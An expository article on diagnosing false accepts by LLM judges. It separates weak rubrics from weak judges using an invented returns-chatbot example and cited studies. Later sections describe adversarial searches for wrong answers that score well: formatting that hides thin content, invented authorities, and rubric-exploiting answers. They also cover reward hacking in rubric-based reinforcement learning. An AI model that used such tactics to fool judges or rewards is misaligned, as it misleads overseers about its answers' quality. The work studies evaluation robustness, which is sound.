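# Telling a weak specification from a weak judge in LLM-based evaluation

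## How an LLM judge applies a written specification

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually those of another language model, against written instructions. The method spread partly because expert graders, who were the older way to grade open-ended text, are slow and expensive. Metrics that match strings of words are a cheap alternative, but they can give a low score to a correct answer in unexpected wording (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, RAND Corporation, 2026).

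The specification is the set of written instructions that state what a good answer must do and avoid. Rubrics, checklists, company policies and the constitutions that some AI developers write for their models are all specifications. Each separately judged item in a specification is a criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric requires one overall judgement, an analytic rubric has separate scores for several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions. The intent behind a specification is what its writers wanted to secure, whether or not they managed to write it down.

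Suppose a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days with a receipt, and a chatbot answers its customers' questions. To find out whether the chatbot's answers are good, the shop writes a specification and has a judge apply it. One criterion reads: "The answer states the return period for electronics."

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the task, the answer and the specification, and often a reference answer or some evidence. For the shop, the evidence would be the returns policy. Without it, the judge cannot verify that the returns period is 30 days. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers especially for factual tasks like this one.

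Evaluations differ in how much they show the judge and how much they ask of it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which covers Thai bar exam essays, the judge receives the question, the official model answer, the candidate's essay and the full grading regulation. It returns a tier from 1 to 8, a score within that tier and a paragraph of justification. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, each call contains the clinical context, the answer and one of the case's thirty criteria, and the judge returns true or false with a short rationale. If the judge's reply is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet, so the judge's formatting error lowers the answer's score. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, never scores a technical failure as zero. Its judge returns either a score from 0 to 3 or "not evaluable",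 and it sees the reference diagnosis for only one criterion.

Other judges compare two answers. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and to finish with A, B or a tie. This comparison identifies the better answer but doesn't show whether either is acceptable, since one of two bad answers can still win.

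Researchers disagree about whether to put the whole specification into one prompt or to ask about each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, make one call per criterion, because a judge that grades several qualities at once may let its view of one affect its grades for the others. Each call returns met, unmet or cannot assess, with an explanation. Dev and colleagues tested both approaches on four sets of expert-graded responses, and their results favoured the single prompt. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders, while splitting it into criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. But separate calls have a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. They make a bad verdict easier to trace to its source, because they record which criteria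 the answer met and the judge's stated reasons. Those reasons deserve some suspicion, since Rao and Callison-Burch themselves regard such explanations as rationalizations after the fact.

### One model, several instruments

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing specifications, uses J(p, x; r) to denote the score that judge J gives answer x to prompt p under specification r. The semicolon separates what the judge grades from the text it grades by.

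Suppose the chatbot tells a customer only that the returns desk will be delighted to help with her headphones. Under a specification r₁ that requires a friendly, clear answer, a judge might give this 9 out of 10. Under r₂, which requires the return period, the same judge should give it 0. J(p, x; r₁) and J(p, x; r₂) involve the same model and answer but measure different properties, so averaging repeated scores under one specification does not estimate the score under the other. Roy and colleagues accordingly treat one model with two rubrics as two evaluators. A claim such as "this judge is 90 percent accurate" is therefore incomplete without the specification.

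Changing the judge can change the scores even when the specification stays the same. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research systems on 65 questions using 931 criteria. OpenAI's DeepResearch averaged 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of individual verdicts.

Sometimes r governs the score only loosely, although the notation may suggest otherwise. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare answers on five criteria, including correctness, safety and style, and then give an overall verdict. A regression estimated how much of the variance in the overall verdict could be explained by the judge's own criterion scores. About 26 percent remained unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and close to 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. These are old models on a single benchmark,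 and a judge might combine its criteria in an orderly way that the regression cannot capture. Still, an evaluator who sees only the overall verdict should not assume that the written criteria produced it.

### From verdicts to one score

When the judge returns a verdict on each criterion, a formula has to merge them. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the plainest version:

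score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is the verdict on it, 1 for met and 0 for unmet (the formula also allows values in between). Suppose the shop has four criteria, and the chatbot sends a short, polite reply that mentions the receipt but omits the period.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the return period for electronics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
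| Says that the customer needs a receipt | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is shorter than 80 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 5 |

The score is 100 × 5/10 = 50. If the judge had wrongly marked the first criterion as met, the score would have been 100. The weights can also distort the score when every verdict is correct. If the shop had given the return period a weight of 2, the same reply would have scored 100 × 5/7, or about 71, and cleared a pass mark of 70. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as compensation, where an answer makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. The weights are part of the specification, so even a judge that applies every criterion perfectly cannot correct them.

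Criteria can also carry negative weights, for things an answer should avoid, and published formulas score these differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalties and divides by the sum of the positive weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits an answer for each penalty it avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Suppose the shop adds a criterion of weight −5, "The answer asks for card details", and an answer meets all four positive criteria but also asks for the card. The first formula gives (10 − 5)/10 = 0.50 and the second gives 10/15 = 0.67. With a pass mark of 0.6, the answer fails under the first formula and passes under the second, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

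A judge that gives graded scores can separate good answers from bad on every criterion and still move its scores more on some criteria than on others, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) observes. If meeting one criterion raises an answer's score from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another raises it only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much as the second, even though the shop gave them equal weight.

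In some systems, the judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns a single number, with no formula to combine separate verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation. An evaluator who later finds a bad answer with a high score has no verdicts on individual criteria to inspect.

### What people do with the scores

Benchmarks are the most familiar use of LLM judges. In *PanCanBench* (2026), GPT-5 grades answers about pancreatic cancer against human-curated criteria, and each model's score is the share of possible points it earned after penalties.

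Judge scores also form part of the evidence that developers publish when they release models. Anthropic's system card of 28 May 2026, the document describing a new model, lists an automated behavioral audit as primary evidence on alignment. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, one model probes the target in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores its behavior across roughly 30 dimensions. In its card of 1 September, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior in that audit.

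A judge's rare mistakes stay rare in a benchmark average, but they become more common when a system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one chatbot answer in a hundred is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A shop that generates one answer per question sends out such an answer 1 percent of the time. If it generates ten and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one of the ten is such an answer, and so that the shop sends one out, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. With a hundred candidates, it is 63 percent.

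A judge that only passes or fails answers produces a milder form of the same effect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N candidates for a task and submits one at random from those the judge accepts. If the candidates are independent of one another, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

P = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

where a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that the judge accepts it at all. As N grows, P approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more sampling cannot lift it further. Take a hard question that the chatbot gets right 10 percent of the time, and a judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Then a = 0.09, s = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, and the ceiling is 0.67. With one candidate the shop sends out a wrong answer 4.5 percent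 of the time, and with very many candidates 33 percent. Right answers also become more common, rising from 9 to 67 percent, which is why people sample at all.

LLM judges often miss the same errors, which limits the value of a second opinion. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts rejected 28 percent of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts to pass, and 49 percent when it had needed five to eight. Repeated sampling alone does not explain the rise, because problems that take more attempts are also harder. Two LLM judges that re-examined the solutions rejected only 24 and 13 percent of the five-to-eight-attempt group.

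Even a judge whose errors cancel out on average overrates the winner. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a simple example in which a change makes a system worse by one unit, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of one unit, and a developer keeps the change only if its measured effect is positive. Changes kept this way look about 1.5 units better than they are. The score used to select the winner is therefore poor evidence of its quality, and the winner needs a fresh measurement.

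*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on how weak checking affects a small model's accuracy in school mathematics. The model solved 20.9 percent of the problems without selection and 77.2 percent when a perfect verifier chose among 32 candidates. Accuracy fell to 53.1 percent when a tenth of the verifier's verdicts were flipped, and to 21.1 percent when half were. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3 percent. Checking the wrong property therefore helped no more than giving random verdicts on the right one, and it was impossible to tell from the final accuracy which fault had caused it.

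In reinforcement learning, the judge's score serves as the reward, so training repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including any kind of bad answer that the judge keeps passing.

### An answer that should have failed

At the invented shop, a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The chatbot wrongly replies that she has 60 days (Roy and colleagues use a similar case). The judge has the returns policy in its prompt, and it marks "The answer states the return period for electronics" as met. This is a false accept, meaning that the judge has passed an answer that violates the intent. A customer who relies on the answer may try to return her headphones on day 45 and be refused.

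The shop can rewrite the criterion to require the correct return period, or it can pay for a stronger judge, but either change may fail to fix the error. A stronger model will pass the answer again if it takes "states the return period" to cover any stated period, and a rewritten criterion will do little if the judge never compared the reply with the policy. The verdict "met" is the same whether the criterion failed to rule the answer out, the judge misapplied the criterion, or the criterion left the case open, so the shop can't tell from the verdict alone which to change.

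## What counts as a weak specification and what as a weak judge

To find out what went wrong with the 60-day answer, an evaluator needs to know what the criterion, correctly read, requires of it. Someone has to work this out from the text without looking at the verdict. Three quantities then describe any answer:

- I: whether the answer meets the intent (yes or no)
- S: whether the answer meets the written text (yes, no or undecided)
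- J: whether the judge accepts the answer (yes or no)

S is undecided when competent readers who know all the relevant facts can reasonably disagree. If the specification has several criteria, S depends on the overall result of applying the weights and pass mark to correct verdicts on each criterion. The shop's four criteria have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the pass mark is 70. If a reply clearly meets three of them and readers disagree only about its politeness, which has a weight of 1, the score is 90 or 100 and S is yes. If they disagree only about the return period, which has a weight of 5, the score is 50 or 100 and S is undecided.

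| I (intent) | S (text) | J = yes | J = no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct accept | False reject: judge error |
| Yes | No | Good answer saved by a judge error | False reject: excessive demand |
| Yes | Undecided | Good answer accepted, undecided case | False reject: undecided case |
| No | Yes | False accept: specification gap | Hidden gap: judge error stops a bad answer |
| No | No | False accept: judge error | Correct reject |
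| No | Undecided | False accept: undecided case | Bad answer rejected, undecided case |

A false accept has I = no and J = yes. S has only one value for each answer, so each false accept is counted once, as a specification gap, a judge error or an undecided case. The three counts therefore add up to the total number of false accepts.

### Three replies about headphones

Suppose the specification has only one criterion, "The answer states the return period for electronics", and the judge has the returns policy, which allows 30 days with a receipt. The judge accepts three bad replies.

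The first is "You have 30 days, and you don't need a receipt." It states the period, so S = yes, but a customer who believes it will come without her receipt and be unable to return her headphones. This is a specification gap. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) reports a real one, found by having language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. The rubric awarded 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. The judge followed the rubric and gave 100 to an answer that asserted 0.0%, but 36 to an honest answer that explained that the documents supported no such number.

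The second reply is "Returns are easy with us!" It contains no period, so S = no, and a judge that credits it has made an error. To find such errors, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria. In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. It refuses to paste a key but cites the rule as its reason. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and the judge answers yes because the key stayed secret. One common kind of error, which Peng and colleagues call partial satisfaction, is treating fragmentary evidence as full compliance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* identifies a narrower form, the missing conjunct,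 in which a criterion requires both A and B and the judge accepts an output that meets only one.

The third reply is "You have about a month." The shop wants customers to know their last day, so I = no. But readers may disagree about whether "about a month" states a 30-day period, so S is undecided. S is also undecided for the 60-day reply, because "the return period" can mean the true period or whatever period the answer gives. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that many rules have a clear core and an uncertain edge, which is where such cases lie.

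Experts also face cases that a specification leaves undecided. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, one candidate reached the right conclusions without naming the section of the law that supported them. The grading regulation did not settle how much this omission mattered, and three human examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 points. Three LLM judges largely agreed with one another on a reading somewhere between the examiners'. Their agreement does not show that the regulation settles the question, since models can share a way of reading that the text does not require.

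The intent can also be hard to establish. Qin and colleagues wrote a certificate for each question, listing what an honest answer must do and which claims it must not make. An early certificate for a question about vitamin D accepted the reply "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the evidence was too weak for a confident answer either way, so they had to tighten the certificate. A written statement of the intent is also a specification, and it can have gaps too.

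### Counting a hundred false accepts

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 bad answers and the judge accepts 100 of them. Two employees then determine S for all 1,000.

| S | Bad answers | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| No | 900 | 35 | 4% |
| Undecided | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Half of the false accepts come from gaps, 35 from judge errors and 15 from undecided cases. The 35 errors may look like the work of a poor judge, but the judge correctly rejected 865 of the 900 answers that the text ruled out. In general,

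P(J = yes | I = no) = Σₛ P(S = s | I = no) × P(J = yes | S = s, I = no)

where the sum runs over the three values of S. The first factor is the share of bad answers with that value of S, which depends on the specification and on where the answers came from. The second is the rate at which the judge accepts them. An attacker that looks for bad answers which meet the text will raise the share of gaps without anyone changing the specification or the judge. The shop's 50, 35 and 15 therefore describe this collection of answers and may not hold for another.

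The table also shows ten bad answers that met the text but that the judge rejected. These are hidden gaps. Perhaps the judge penalized the tone, or detected the false claim about receipts and marked down the wrong criterion for it. An evaluator who examines only false accepts will miss all ten. If the shop then switches to a judge that applies the text perfectly, the 35 judge errors disappear, but false accepts from gaps rise from 50 to 60 because the new judge accepts these ten answers too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers in reinforcement learning, concludes that a better verifier does not fix a misspecified rubric.

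Most studies don't record S, so few published results can be divided this way. Roy and colleagues report a Verified Fool Rate, the share of attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate verifier finds to violate the criterion's intent. Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited when an answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest reference answer. Both measures combine I with J.

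The omission matters in Roy and colleagues' version of the 60-day answer, which gets a high score under a vague rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A false return period isn't factual, so if the judge had the policy, S = no and the judge made an error, though Roy and colleagues present the high score as a weakness of the rubric. They treat the rubric and the judge as a single instrument, which is reasonable for measuring how often the combination fails. Finding the faulty part requires reading the text for each case or running an experiment that varies the two separately, such as a 2 by 2 comparison of judges and specifications.

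Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) give the closest published version of the distinction in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. In their method, an agent explores a code repository and writes a rubric of criteria for a task, and a judge applies the criteria to proposed code changes (patches). They define the ideal score by all the requirements that the task imposes and that a reader can check from the task description and the patch. Any difference between these requirements and the rubric is item-sampling error, and any difference between the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts on the criteria is rating error. They have no separate category for undecided cases and acknowledge that their measurements do not establish how often the rubrics omit requirements or the judge gives wrong verdicts.

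### Criteria that demand too much

Item-sampling error also includes criteria that the task doesn't justify. If the shop requires an answer to quote the returns policy word for word, "You have 30 days, and please bring your receipt" fails even though it tells the customer all she needs. I = yes and S = no, so the false reject comes from the specification. If the judge overlooks this requirement and passes the answer, it reaches the right result by mistake.

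A judge can also invent a requirement. Peng and colleagues call this requirement expansion, and saw judges insist on specific wording or reasoning that the criterion didn't include. If the shop's criterion requires only the period and the judge fails the same reply for not quoting the policy, S = yes and the false reject is a judge error, even though the verdict is the same in both cases.

Gerek and colleagues scored 500 reference patches, the solutions that the projects had adopted. The average was 0.814 out of 1, and 47 patches scored below 0.5. They list three possible reasons for a failed criterion, which the scores do not distinguish: an unnecessary requirement, a real shortcoming in the patch, or an incorrect judgment.

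Sometimes one bad criterion causes errors in both directions. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes faulty answer keys, which are criteria that take points from correct answers because their content is wrong or out of date. Suppose the shop extends its return period to 45 days but keeps a criterion that requires the answer "30 days". Even a perfect judge would then fail the correct answer and pass the old one.

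### Evidence that never reached the judge

Suppose the shop asks for "the correct return period" but leaves the returns policy out of the judge's prompt, and the judge accepts "60 days". S must reflect all the facts, including those the judge didn't have, so S = no and the verdict contradicts the text. But even a more careful judge with the same prompt could only have guessed. The error comes from the incomplete input, and the shop should count it separately.

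Suppose that 10 of the 35 judge errors came from missing evidence. The hundred false accepts then consist of 50 gaps in the specification, 25 misapplications by the judge, 10 cases of missing evidence and 15 undecided cases. Missing evidence explains none of the 50 gaps, because a judge with all the facts should still accept those answers under the specification's text. It doesn't explain the undecided cases either, because readers disagree on them even with all the facts. If the judge could have answered "cannot assess" when evidence was missing, as Rao and Callison-Burch's framework allows, then the error is partly due to its guessing.

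In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a judge passed more wrong spreadsheets when it was not given the computed values of their cells, even though the rubrics and judge model were the same. It passed between 29.5 and 35.2 percent of the wrong spreadsheets over three gradings when it had the values, and 43 to 52 percent when it did not.

A specification can create this problem by requiring something the judge cannot check. In a medical example from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, the rubric required named studies with their sample sizes. An answer that invented the studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer that reported there were no trials scored 0.14. The evaluator could drop the criterion or give the judge a way to look up studies, but switching to another judge with no better access to the literature would probably help little.

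Missing evidence does not excuse a judge for overlooking a fault that a careful reader could have found in the same input. Gerek and colleagues examined a patch that scored 0.943 even though it contained a badly formed line that stopped the software from loading. The judge could not run the code, but the line was visible in the patch. As they point out, the case does not show that finding the defect required running the code.

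### How much a judge should infer

All the classifications so far assume that the judge should apply only the text of the specification. On this literal view, a requirement that its writers forgot to include is a flaw in the specification, not in the judge. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) makes the underlying point that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric. On the purposive view, the judge should also use the evident intent to fill gaps in the text. Lawyers have a similar dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the familiar example of a park that bans vehicles, where a court must decide whether the ban covers an ambulance. A literal reader may keep the ambulance out, while a purposive reader will probably let it in.

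The two views assign different blame for the same false accept. On the literal view, the judge was right to accept "You have 30 days, and you don't need a receipt", and the fault is a gap in the specification. On the purposive view, the fault is the judge's, because it had the policy in its prompt, could infer that the shop would never want to mislead customers about receipts, and should have rejected the reply.

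This can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose the intent is clear from the policy in 40 of the shop's 50 gaps and in 10 of its 15 undecided cases.

| Category | Literal view | Purposive view |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | 50 | 10 |
| Judge error, including missing evidence | 35 | 85 |
| Undecided | 15 | 5 |

Entries in the first column are reasons to rewrite the specification, and those in the second are reasons to replace the judge. Companies that sell judges and consultants who write specifications each have an obvious reason to prefer the column that faults the other's work.

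The best argument for literal judging is that it lets the authors see gaps in their specification. A purposive judge that quietly rejects the receipt answer protects the customer but hides the omission, and the next judge may be less perceptive. The judge may also mistake its own preferences for the authors' intent. Requirement expansion and purposive judging can look identical to an observer because both enforce a demand that nobody wrote down. A court that chooses between readings should ideally give public reasons, which others can criticise or appeal.

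However, no specification writer can anticipate every bad answer. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* observes that the negative criteria in its rubrics name only the errors their writer anticipated. A judge that ignores an obvious falsehood because no criterion mentions it is of little use to a team that needs to stop bad answers now.

Human labels don't resolve the dispute, because human graders apply their own conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares automatic judges with human raters on several graded scales, including one for the cohesion of essays by language learners. Raters may judge cohesion by the standard of other learners' essays, even though the rubric doesn't call for this. Where the meaning of a grade seemed to depend on such background knowledge, all the LLM judges' scores differed from the human scores in the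 same direction. Literal reading is one possible explanation, but the data cannot distinguish it from shared training or a tendency to avoid top grades. An evaluator who wants labels for S should therefore ask people to apply the text, and collect labels for I separately.

The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a flexible one, which told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one, which required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. For coding agents, the strict prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 percentage points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Their measure averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, and this comparison used a fifth of the benchmark. Neither prompt is fully purposive, but the results suggest that an evaluator can't assume every model will respond to an instruction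 in the same way.

Before collecting any verdicts, the evaluator therefore has to state the rule for judging and give it to both the judge and the people who determine S. The shop might write, "Apply each criterion as written, and flag any answer that meets it but contradicts the policy," or "Reject any answer that contradicts the policy, even if no criterion mentions the contradiction." The second instruction adds a requirement to the specification, so the receipt answer now has S = no, and a judge that accepts it makes an error under either view. The first instruction is more useful for diagnosis because the flags show gaps in the specification. The second may be safer for a judge that screens a live chatbot's answers.

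### Two older versions of the problem

In educational testing, the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term construct underrepresentation for a test that covers only part of the construct, which is the ability or quality the test is meant to measure. A driving test with no junctions, for example, underrepresents the ability to drive. Messick also described the opposite fault, in which a score depends on something outside the construct, as when difficult wording in a mathematics test lowers the marks of pupils who can do the mathematics. The first fault corresponds to a specification gap and the second, in this example, to a criterion that requires too much.

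*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a short checklist can matter even with perfect scoring. It used answers to science questions that were constructed so that the correct verdict on each of the ten checklist items per question was known in advance. One standard statistic treats the ten items as a sample from a wider domain and estimates how often a pass or fail on the sample would match the result for the whole domain. For an error-free scorer, the estimate was 75 to 85 percent, depending on the pass mark. The LLM judge's pass-or-fail decisions on the ten items differed from the correct ones in only 4 to 10 percent of cases.

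Gerek and colleagues found a related effect when they generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks. Scores for a task's patches varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated runs of the judge with the same rubric. This measures consistency, so it doesn't show which rubric was right.

The analogy with exams no longer holds when someone optimizes against the specification. A driving test can omit junctions and still rank learners fairly well, because those who drive well elsewhere usually handle junctions well too. But an attacker that can read the criteria has no reason to preserve that correlation and may satisfy every listed item while failing at everything else. People also tend to write down the criteria that occur to them, so the criteria are not a random sample of the intent, which Zhu's statistic assumes checklist items are. Finally, underrepresentation describes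 a whole test, whereas a specification gap concerns a particular answer, so an incomplete specification may produce no false accepts until an answer falls into one of its gaps.

Software testing has a closer parallel. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program has behaved correctly, and the difficulty of determining this is called the oracle problem, which Barr and colleagues surveyed in 2015. Hasanbeig and colleagues call a rubric a test oracle written in natural language. Oracles written in code also have gaps and excessive requirements. Gerek and colleagues describe a task in Django, a web framework, where the goal was to stop default sorting rules from affecting how a database query groups its results. One patch also removed the effect of sorting that a user had explicitly requested, but it passed because the tests never checked for this. In another task, a test required the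 exact text "0-0-0" for an invalid date, which the task description never mentioned, and none of the fifteen submitted patches passed.

A computer runs a written test mechanically, so S and J coincide unless the test environment is faulty, and a false accept means that the test was too weak. With an LLM judge, S and J can differ. In a third Django task, the only effective change in each of four patches was the same change to a default setting. Under one rubric, the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. An ordinary test of that setting would have given all four the same result.

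## Searching for wrong answers that score well

The shop and its hundred false accepts are fictional. To collect real ones, an evaluator could wait for them to turn up among a chatbot's ordinary answers, but this is slow if the chatbot rarely gives a bad answer or the judge rarely passes one. Researchers therefore use an attacker, a model or search procedure that looks for answers that score well and are bad. The search has five steps:

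1. The evaluator chooses which criteria to attack.
2. The attacker writes answers, or selects them from a model's ordinary output.
3. The judge scores the answers under the specification.
4. A reference check decides which of the high-scoring answers are really bad, without seeing their scores. It can be a test, a certificate like those of Qin and colleagues, another model or a panel of people.
5. The evaluator keeps the answers that the check confirms as bad.

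The checker doesn't see the scores in step 4 because it may look less carefully for faults if it knows an answer scored 9. Its label would then partly repeat the judge's verdict.

At the shop, the return period is the natural criterion to attack first because it has the most weight. But attacking one criterion at a time can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the whole rubric at once. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

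### What the attacker sees and how often it tries

An attacker that can read the specification can tailor its answer to satisfy the requirements, or appear to. Roy and colleagues give their attacker the criterion, a user's question, a good reference answer and one of six general strategies, such as hiding thin content behind impressive formatting or appealing to invented authorities. The attacker writes one answer per call and gets no feedback on its score.

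Yang and colleagues' attacker learns from a record of earlier attempts, their outcomes and the changes made to the rubric since. In each round, it writes an answer and names a defect in it. A judge grades the answer on every criterion, and if the answer passes them all, another model checks whether the named defect is present and serious. If it is, the system revises the rubric before the next attack. Naming the defect makes the check easier, since confirming that an answer puts Paris in Asia is simpler than searching it for any possible error. However, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is both attacker and checker, so it may miss the same kind of defect in both roles. Roy and colleagues, by contrast, use models from three developers.

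Feedback probably also changes the kind of false accept that a search finds. An attacker that reads only the specification will look for what the wording allows. One that also sees the judge's verdicts can target that judge's mistakes, even where the specification is clear. Searches of the same specification with and without feedback could therefore find very different proportions of specification gaps and judge errors.

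The number of attempts matters too, just as the number of candidates does when a system keeps the best of several answers. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a false accept, the chance of at least one is about 7 percent after seven attempts and more than 99 percent after 500. A report that an attacker "broke" a criterion therefore means little without the number of attempts. Yang and colleagues allow up to seven rounds and stop early after three in a row without an accepted revision. An attacker that can exploit a weakness in one attempt out of ten would still fail three times in a row 73 percent of the time, so stopping early does not show that the rubric is sound.

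Searches also differ in what counts as success. Yang and colleagues require the answer to pass every criterion, which is stricter than the shop's pass mark and would exclude a bad answer that scores 80. Roy and colleagues require a high score on only one criterion, so the same answer might fail the others. A 40 percent success rate would therefore mean something different in each study.

Having the attacker write out whole answers seems to help. Yang and colleagues measured how often the finished rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. The full method reached 77.1 percent, compared with 71.7 percent without the written answers, 72.8 percent without the adversarial aim, and 70.1 percent for a rubric generated directly from the question. These figures measure the quality of the repaired rubrics, not the number of weaknesses the attacker found.

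Instead of writing wrong answers, an evaluator can also generate many ordinary answers and send the highest-scoring ones to the reference check. This finds only mistakes the model actually makes, so it misses rarer ones that an attacker could construct. Because these answers were selected for their scores, the evaluator needs to score them again before counting them.

### The Verified Fool Rate

Roy and colleagues have the most fully documented version of the procedure. For a criterion r, their Verified Fool Rate is

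VFR(r) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[J(pᵢ, xᵢ; r) ≥ τ] × V(pᵢ, xᵢ, r)

Here xᵢ is the attacker's answer to question pᵢ, J is the judge's score and τ is the threshold for a high score. The bracketed term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. V is 1 if the verifier, a reference check, labels the answer an exploit. An attack therefore succeeds only if its answer reaches the threshold and the verifier labels it an exploit. N also includes unsuccessful attacks.

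Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 500 attacks per criterion, DeepSeek-V3 judged them, and Mistral Large 3 was the verifier. The threshold was a score of 7 out of 10. If 300 of the 500 attacks score at least 7 and the verifier labels 232 of those as exploits, the exploit rate is 232/500, or 46.4 percent.

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from their method, PReMISE, with rubrics from five earlier ones: Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric. AgentEval derives its criteria from a description of the task, and the others derive theirs from people's choices between pairs of answers. The table gives averages over four datasets of such choices. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judges, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

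| Rubric source | Verified Fool Rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 51.7% | 0.558 |
| AutoRule | 50.2% | 0.513 |
| PReMISE, before refinement | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| CritiQ | 43.9% | 0.358 |
| AgentEval | 33.0% | 0.582 |
| Auto-Rubric | 29.7% | 0.319 |
| PReMISE, refined with a limit on lost agreement | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| PReMISE, refined without the limit | 29.9% | 0.488 |

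Agreement between judges gave little protection. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate, which can happen if all three judges fall for the same answers. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate, but on the one dataset where Roy and colleagues measured relevance, its average criterion was relevant to only 3 percent of the questions. They suggest that this gave the attacker little to exploit, but criteria that rarely apply are also of little use.

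The last two rows show what happened when Roy and colleagues had a model rewrite the PReMISE criteria using examples of answers that the judge had wrongly passed. In the limited version, they accepted a rewrite only if, on held-out data, it lowered the fool rate without lowering agreement. In the final audit, the fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, but agreement also fell, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit, the fool rate fell to 29.9 percent and agreement to 0.488. Repeated runs of the judge also disagreed about the winner more often, in 27.4 percent of comparisons with the limit and 31.3 percent without it, up from 26.3 percent before the rewrites.

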